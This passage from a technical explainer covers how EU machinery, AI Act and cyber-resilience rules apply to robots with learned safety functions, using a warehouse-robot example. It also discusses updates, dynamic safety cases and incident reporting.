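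The Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of its guide to the Machinery Regulation on 5 November 2026, including one on protection against corruption. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that this chapter covers section 1.1.9 and the parts of section 1.2.1 on external influences and logs. The Commission released the four chapters as a "temporary and partial publication", so details may still change. The Commission's guide is not legally binding.

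Testing organisations have begun preparing their own procedures. DGUV's *GS-IFA-M25* (2026), published in July, sets out how its testers check protection against corruption as part of a type examination. DGUV awards no separate mark for passing, because the test covers only the legal minimum.

### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

Part A of Annex I covers systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It applies whether a company sells the system separately or builds it into a machine. For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole robot. If a robot maker buys a detector that has already passed, installing it does not by itself require a second independent assessment.

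The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Suppose the person detector triggers the warehouse robot's stop, and its developers freeze its weights before sale. On a narrow reading, the detector is not self-evolving because its behaviour no longer changes. On a broad reading, it is self-evolving because it acquired its behaviour through machine learning.

The wording favours the narrow reading, because "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning approaches" if every learned model counted. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats the two as separate properties. Recital 55 also excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a frozen model. But the same sentence describes the excluded software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which fits the safety controller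 much better than a trained detector.

The purpose of the rule favours the broad reading. Recital 54 justifies independent assessment by citing data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen detector depends on its training data and is just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning. Section 1.2.1 also bans changes a machine makes to its own settings or rules if they could lead to a hazardous situation. Few makers could show that a safety function that kept learning in service met that condition, so Part A would cover very little under the narrow reading.

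Some testing organisations have adopted the broad reading. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives a working definition that includes models trained before use. Intertek (2025) says the regulation focuses on a system's capability to adapt, not only on when it learns, although it acknowledges that most deployed models have fixed parameters. Intertek's shorter *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* says only that pretrained models "may" qualify. Both organisations do conformity assessments, so they stand to gain work from the broad reading.

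The choice of reading matters most for built-in detectors. On the narrow reading, a robot maker could assess its own frozen detector, because the robot is not in Annex I. If a supplier sold the same detector separately, it would still be in Part B as a device for detecting people. The supplier would probably need a notified body on either reading, because no harmonised standard under the regulation yet covers the detector's AI.

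The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the Commission's guide, has not settled the question. Its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions reports that in October the draft text still lacked full approval within the group. Even an agreed text would not bind a court. Until a court rules or the legislators amend the regulation, a maker planning to sell a robot with a learned safety function would be wise to involve a notified body.

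A notified body also needs a criterion for assessing the detector. The regulation sets no limit on how many crouching workers a detector may miss, so the maker has to propose a limit and defend it, as in any safety case.

### Further duties for systems that learn

The regulation contains other duties for "self-evolving" machinery that operates with varying levels of autonomy. They are not limited to learned safety functions, so on the broad reading they could also apply to a robot whose learned policy only does the task:

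- The risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the robot's behaviour develops in the way the maker intends.
- The control system must not make the robot act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The maker must enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the robot so that it stays safe.
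- Where relevant, the robot must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

For the warehouse robot, the second duty could mean that a written rule keeps the arm within a marked area whatever the policy commands. Showing that the rule works would be much easier than showing that the policy never moves the arm outside the area. The rule would not protect a worker already inside the area.

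### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's main rules

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which can include AI safety components in products that need an independent assessment. A learned safety function in a robot could therefore have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, but only a few of its articles apply to those under Section B.

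The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. It must do this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements start to apply to high-risk AI in other products.

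The data rules could matter a great deal for the person detector. The AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended use. A maker whose images showed almost no crouching workers would struggle to meet a similar requirement for a warehouse where people crouch all day.

Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can use those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that follows them is presumed to meet the AI requirements they cover. This helps only once those standards are available, and their delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

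Supporters of the change argue that it avoids duplicate work. EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should not have to assess an AI safety component under one law and then the complete machine under another. A single procedure could also be safer, because the same assessor would consider the detector together with the stopping distance it has to support.

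European trade unions objected to the change, which could weaken protections for workers. EUROGIP says the actual effect will depend on the content of rules that the Commission has yet to write. The list of provisions to carry over also leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Other EU law already requires employers to consult workers when they introduce new technology, but this only partly makes up for the loss.

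### A controller that is not meant to protect anyone

The same July regulation clarified when an AI system counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A system fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It does not qualify merely because it is part of a machine, or if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance.

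The warehouse robot's policy has no safety function by this test, because its purpose is to move boxes. But the European Union added a second test, under which an AI system also counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A faulty policy could swing the arm into a worker, so the policy probably qualifies. A maker might argue otherwise if a conventional safety system prevented the injury whatever the policy did. Because of the scanner, the maker could argue this for the base, but not for the arm.

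Even so, the strictest rules may not apply to the policy. An AI safety component is high-risk only if the product that contains it must also undergo an independent assessment. Part A of the Machinery Regulation requires that assessment only for learned systems that ensure safety functions, which the regulation defines as functions that serve a protective measure. The policy does not serve a protective measure, so it would not trigger the assessment on its own.

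As a result, the learned component most likely to cause an injury may get no independent review before sale. The maker must still assess the component's risks and ensure that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations, but it can declare its own compliance. A maker could also describe a borderline system as a convenience feature. The second test makes that harder under the AI Act, but the Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety function has no equivalent test.

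### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that connect to a network or another device, including robots. It also covers attacks that could not injure anyone, which the Machinery Regulation does not. Makers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also keep a list of each product's software components and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

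Some of these duties would affect how robot makers commonly use ROS 2. Its security features are off by default, so a maker would have to switch them on or protect the messages another way. The maker must also check the open-source components it uses, and would find it hard to justify a ROS 2 version as outdated as the one in Unitree's G1.

The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*. That is almost 11 months after the security duties for machinery begin.

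Manufacturers wanted the two dates to match. CEMA, the agricultural machinery association, complained in its *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) that the harmonised standards would not appear until late 2026. CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* records a similar request from makers of construction equipment. The complaint about the standards was reasonable, since a company cannot redesign a controller in a few weeks, but a delay would have left workers without these protections for longer. In April 2026 the European Commission said it did not foresee a delay.

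### Two versions of the warehouse robot

The table compares the warehouse robot with its laser scanner and a version in which a built-in person detector with frozen weights triggers the stop. It assumes that the maker sells both in the EU after 20 January 2027:

| Question | Scanner triggers the stop | Person detector triggers the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Do the duties on corruption apply? | Yes | Yes, and the detector's weights become safety-critical data |
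| Does a notified body have to assess the detector? | No, because it has no safety function | Yes on the broad reading, no on the narrow reading |
| Does a notified body have to assess the policy? | No | No, unless the policy also performs a safety function |
| Will the new AI requirements apply by August 2028? | Probably not | Probably on the broad reading, at least to the detector |
| Does the Cyber Resilience Act apply? | Yes | Yes |

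In the first version, the suppliers of the scanner and safety controller deal with the rules for Part B, and the robot maker can rely on their assessments. The robot maker still has to show that the field is long enough and that the arm is safe. The second version needs more evidence, but it could protect people around the arm whom the scanner cannot detect, so easier paperwork alone is not a good reason to choose the scanner.

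### The United States

American federal law has no equivalent system for assessing industrial robots before they go on sale. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, mainly regulates employers. It has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and the duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards.

Customers often require robots to meet voluntary standards such as R15.08, and makers may pay a testing company for a certificate. After an injury, a court may have to decide whether the design was defective. An American maker could therefore sell the version with the learned detector without asking whether it is "self-evolving", but its customers and insurers might still want the evidence that a notified body would request.

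## What happens to certificates and arguments after an update?

A certificate applies to the version that the assessor examined, so after every update someone has to work out how much of it still holds. Safety engineers prefer not to change a robot that has passed its tests, because a hasty patch could, for example, delay the message that stops the robot's arm. Security engineers want to fix a known flaw within days, because attackers can use a published flaw against every robot that still has it.

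Learned components add to the problem because developers retrain them often. Testing a person detector to PL d would take a thousand robots about 125 days, so a maker that retrained it every three months would never finish testing any version. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) classes an evaluation of a previous version as an undercutting defeater, because it leaves a gap between evidence and claim. The robot maker may not even choose when to update, since, as Lee and colleagues point out in their work on AI safety cases, suppliers may update their models outside the system owner's control.

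### Three updates to the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse robot gets three updates. A patch fixes a flaw in its DDS library that let a malformed message crash a node. Developers retrain the person detector with more images of crouching workers. They also train the policy on a new task, placing boxes on shelves above head height.

| Update | Evidence that survives | Evidence to redo | Whom to tell |
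|---|---|---|---|
| DDS patch | Failure rate of the base's stop, stopping tests, accuracy of the detector | Message delays under full load, SROS2 settings, behaviour when messages stop | The warehouse, and any certifier whose certificate names the old version |
| Retrained detector | Failure rate of the base's stop, requirements on the detector | Checks on the new data, all accuracy tests, tests of the arm near people | The warehouse, and the notified body if it approved the detector |
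| New task | Failure rates of the scanner and controller, message encryption | Hazard analysis, stopping and stability tests, detector tests with the arm raised | The integrator, the warehouse and its workers, and sometimes a notified body |

The DDS patch could delay the robot's response even though it doesn't change what the robot decides. In the earlier calculation, the arm had only 5 centimetres to spare, and at 1 metre per second an extra delay of 50 milliseconds would use that up. If the robot runs safety-certified middleware, the supplier also has to confirm that the certificate covers the patched version.

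Retraining the detector leaves much less intact, because it can change the detector's response to any image. The argument for the arm relies on the detector, even if the scanner still triggers the base's stop. If the detector triggers the stop and has an EU type-examination certificate, the maker must inform the notified body of every modification that may affect conformity and get an additional approval. The notified body's only deadline for finishing its review is the certificate's expiry, which can be up to five years after issue. The maker of a certified laser scanner with a security flaw could face the same wait.

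The new task changes no safety hardware, but it creates a new hazard, because a box could now fall on someone's head. It also raises the robot's centre of mass. If the centre of mass is 20 centimetres behind the front wheels, braking at 2 metres per second squared will tip the robot forward once it is higher than about 98 centimetres. The old stopping tests were done with the arm low, so they would not have revealed this.

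### Making updates easier to approve

Keeping the safety functions on separate hardware helps most with the DDS patch. Engineers still have to check that the patch has not opened a new connection between that hardware and the main computer.

Signed updates let the robot reject software that the maker did not approve. With rollback, the robot keeps the old version and returns to it if the new one fails its start-up checks. Rollback also brings back any flaw the update fixed, and an attacker might trigger it, because the old version still has a valid signature. The maker therefore needs a way to block versions with serious flaws. If no acceptable version is left, the robot should stay parked.

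An impact analysis starts with the changed files and traces which claims depend on them. It should compare each update with the version the assessor examined, not just with the previous version. Ten updates that each add 5 milliseconds to the arm's response would also use up the 5 centimetres, though none would look important on its own.

Regression tests repeat a fixed set of hazardous scenarios after each change. Suppose the old detector found 980 of 1,000 staged workers and the retrained one finds 985. The retrained detector may find 12 workers the old one missed but miss seven the old one found. The reviewer needs to see those seven, because they could all be people reaching through a shelf, whom the old detector found reliably. Developers will gradually tune the model to scenarios they see often, so the testers should keep some scenarios secret and add new ones.

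The maker can also agree on a change plan with the assessor in advance. For the detector, the plan might allow new training images but not a new camera, fix the pass marks for each posture, and require a full review if detection gets worse for any group. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. The Machinery Regulation allows a type-examination certificate to carry conditions, which might include such a plan, but it does not say that a plan can replace the additional approval.

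Some patches are too urgent to delay until testing is finished. The warehouse could then install the patch at once and let the robot work only in aisles closed to people until the results are in. It could instead disconnect the unpatched robot from the network, if the robot can work offline.

### When does a change count as a substantial modification?

Software updates were one reason for replacing the old Machinery Directive. A marked-up draft of the new law, published by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022), lists how updates affect a machine's behaviour after sale among the concerns. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the directive also left users unsure whether an upgraded machine needed a new CE mark, the maker's sign that a product meets EU law.

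Under the new regulation, a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service is a "substantial modification" only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

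Anyone who makes such a change in the course of their work takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine or the affected part, including assessing its conformity and signing a new declaration. If the warehouse's own engineers teach the robot to fill high shelves, and it then needs a wider base to stay upright, the warehouse becomes the manufacturer. If the maker had planned for the task from the start, the same change would not be a substantial modification, but the maker would still be responsible for the robot's safety. Dealers and importers face a lower threshold, because they become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

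The definition of substantial modification fits learned components badly. Suppose the warehouse retrains the detector on its own photographs, and the detector then misses more crouching workers. An existing risk has increased, but the remedy may be better training data rather than a guard or a wider base. Read literally, the definition would not cover this change. Official guidance doesn't resolve this yet, because IBF Solutions lists four chapters of the Commission's guide as published, and none is the one on substantial modification.

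FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), from a Dutch industry association, stresses thorough documentation and risk assessment. The German supplier item recommends following an accident insurer's seven-step plan until the regulation applies, and advises assessing every modification separately. Separate assessment is sensible for a new gripper, but with frequent software updates it could miss the kind of gradual change described above.

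The logs required by the duties described earlier should at least show what changed. As Stein and Sonnenburg note in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (2025), the duties apply to legitimate interventions too, so a maker's routine patch should leave a record. But the log only has to go back five years, so if an accident happens in the sixth year after an update, the record of that update may be gone.

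The regulation also limits the log's purpose to demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, which gives an injured worker or a researcher no right to see it. The five-year rule refers to "safety software", which may not include the policy. The robot must still collect evidence that someone modified the policy, but the regulation sets no clear period for keeping that evidence.

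### Safety cases that change in operation

A dynamic safety case uses data from the working robot to update the argument. The safety performance indicators described earlier supply the data.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such indicators into changes in confidence. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

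- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose the warehouse robot's detector passed 90 checks and failed eight. Belief is then 0.90, disbelief 0.08 and uncertainty 0.02. During operation, the robot evaluates ten new images at a time. The method first adds the new observations to the old ones. If there were failures, it then applies a penalty that moves some belief to disbelief. This example assumes that the share moved equals the disbelief calculated from the ten images alone, which is 3/12, or 25%, after three failures:

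| Situation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new images | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| After ten passes | 0.909 | 0.073 | 0.018 |
| After seven passes and three failures, without the penalty | 0.882 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
| After seven passes and three failures, with the penalty | 0.661 | 0.320 | 0.018 |

Three failures would barely lower the belief without the penalty, but with it the robot would need 27 sets of ten passes to bring the belief back above 0.90. This asymmetry is deliberate, because a failure may call for immediate action, while a pass is only weak evidence of safety.

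Herd and colleagues tested the method on a learned traffic-cone detector for a car driving through simulated roadworks. In design-time tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. During the drives, an image counted as a failure if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Belief dropped when cones hid one another and recovered slowly afterwards. On a stretch without failures, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. More uncertainty remained after a short night drive because it produced few observations.

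The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, but the warehouse robot could check the detector only against its scanner. The method also assumes that successive sets of images are independent, and they are not when a worker stays crouched for several seconds.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, connect confidence to the operating domain instead. Their case study is a car that parks itself and brakes when a learned detector finds an obstacle. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a hidden pedestrian, and trace it back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. They include these conditions in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each.

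The network also includes the coverage of the training data, the test results and the model's uncertainty. To estimate that uncertainty, the researchers run the model several times with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary. As the car drives, the network recalculates the confidence using the current conditions. On the warehouse robot, confidence in the detector could fall when the robot entered a dark aisle, even if the detector's own scores stayed high.

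The researchers built a prototype and ran it in a driving simulator while a script changed the weather. The prototype produced confidence values during the drive, but the researchers did not report whether low values predicted missed pedestrians or prevented collisions. Experts supply many of the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine the limits of the operating domain. The published example of refined limits contradicts itself. For the same light, visibility and sun angle, one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 kilometres per hour, while another allows speeds above 56.64 if rain is not too heavy.

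### Can a confidence figure hide a bad argument?

*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. These measures can also mislead when nobody manipulates them. If whoever wrote the safety case forgot that a raised box can fall, every indicator could look good for a year and overall confidence would rise, although nobody had argued that the box was safe. A lenient threshold can also inflate confidence. Under the rule in the cone study, a detector that missed four out of ten cones in every image would never record a failure, so confidence in it would keep growing.

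Herd and colleagues respond that their figures belong to individual claims, so an auditor can trace each change back to the observations behind it. They intend the figures to prompt actions such as closer human supervision or retraining. People still have to examine the argument itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until its assessors have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. It also calls for a way to add defeaters found after deployment. *Defeater Cards* proposes that assessors record their reasons for each decision, especially when they dismiss a defeater.

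This answer is convincing when confidence falls, because slowing the robot down usually does little harm even if the alarm is false. It is much weaker when confidence rises. Even after a year of good figures, the robot should not be allowed to work faster or closer to people until someone has also looked for hazards that the indicators don't measure.

### Incident reports

Reports from other warehouses could reveal such hazards, but existing systems collect few of these reports. In Europe, a maker that has reason to believe its robot breaks the Machinery Regulation and endangers people must immediately inform the national authorities. An injury alone does not trigger this duty, so a maker that considers its robot compliant may have nothing to report.

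EU countries must also send the Commission data every five years on accidents and serious "close calls" involving the product categories in Annex I, which include learned safety functions but not industrial robots as such. Countries report on other categories only if their absence from the annex causes concern. With five years between reports, developers may have replaced a faulty detector many times before anyone sees a pattern in the accidents.

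In the United States, employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. If a robot was involved, they do not have to state which software version it was running. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a separate reporting duty, but it does not cover a detector that misses a worker when no attacker is involved.

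Injury reports also leave out most of a detector's mistakes. If a thousand robots each had 263 encounters a day and their detectors missed one person in 110,000, the detectors would miss about 870 people in a year. A scanner that caught 99% of those misses would leave about nine. Even if all nine led to reported injuries, the other 860 or so misses would be recorded only in the robots' logs, which only the maker might ever read.
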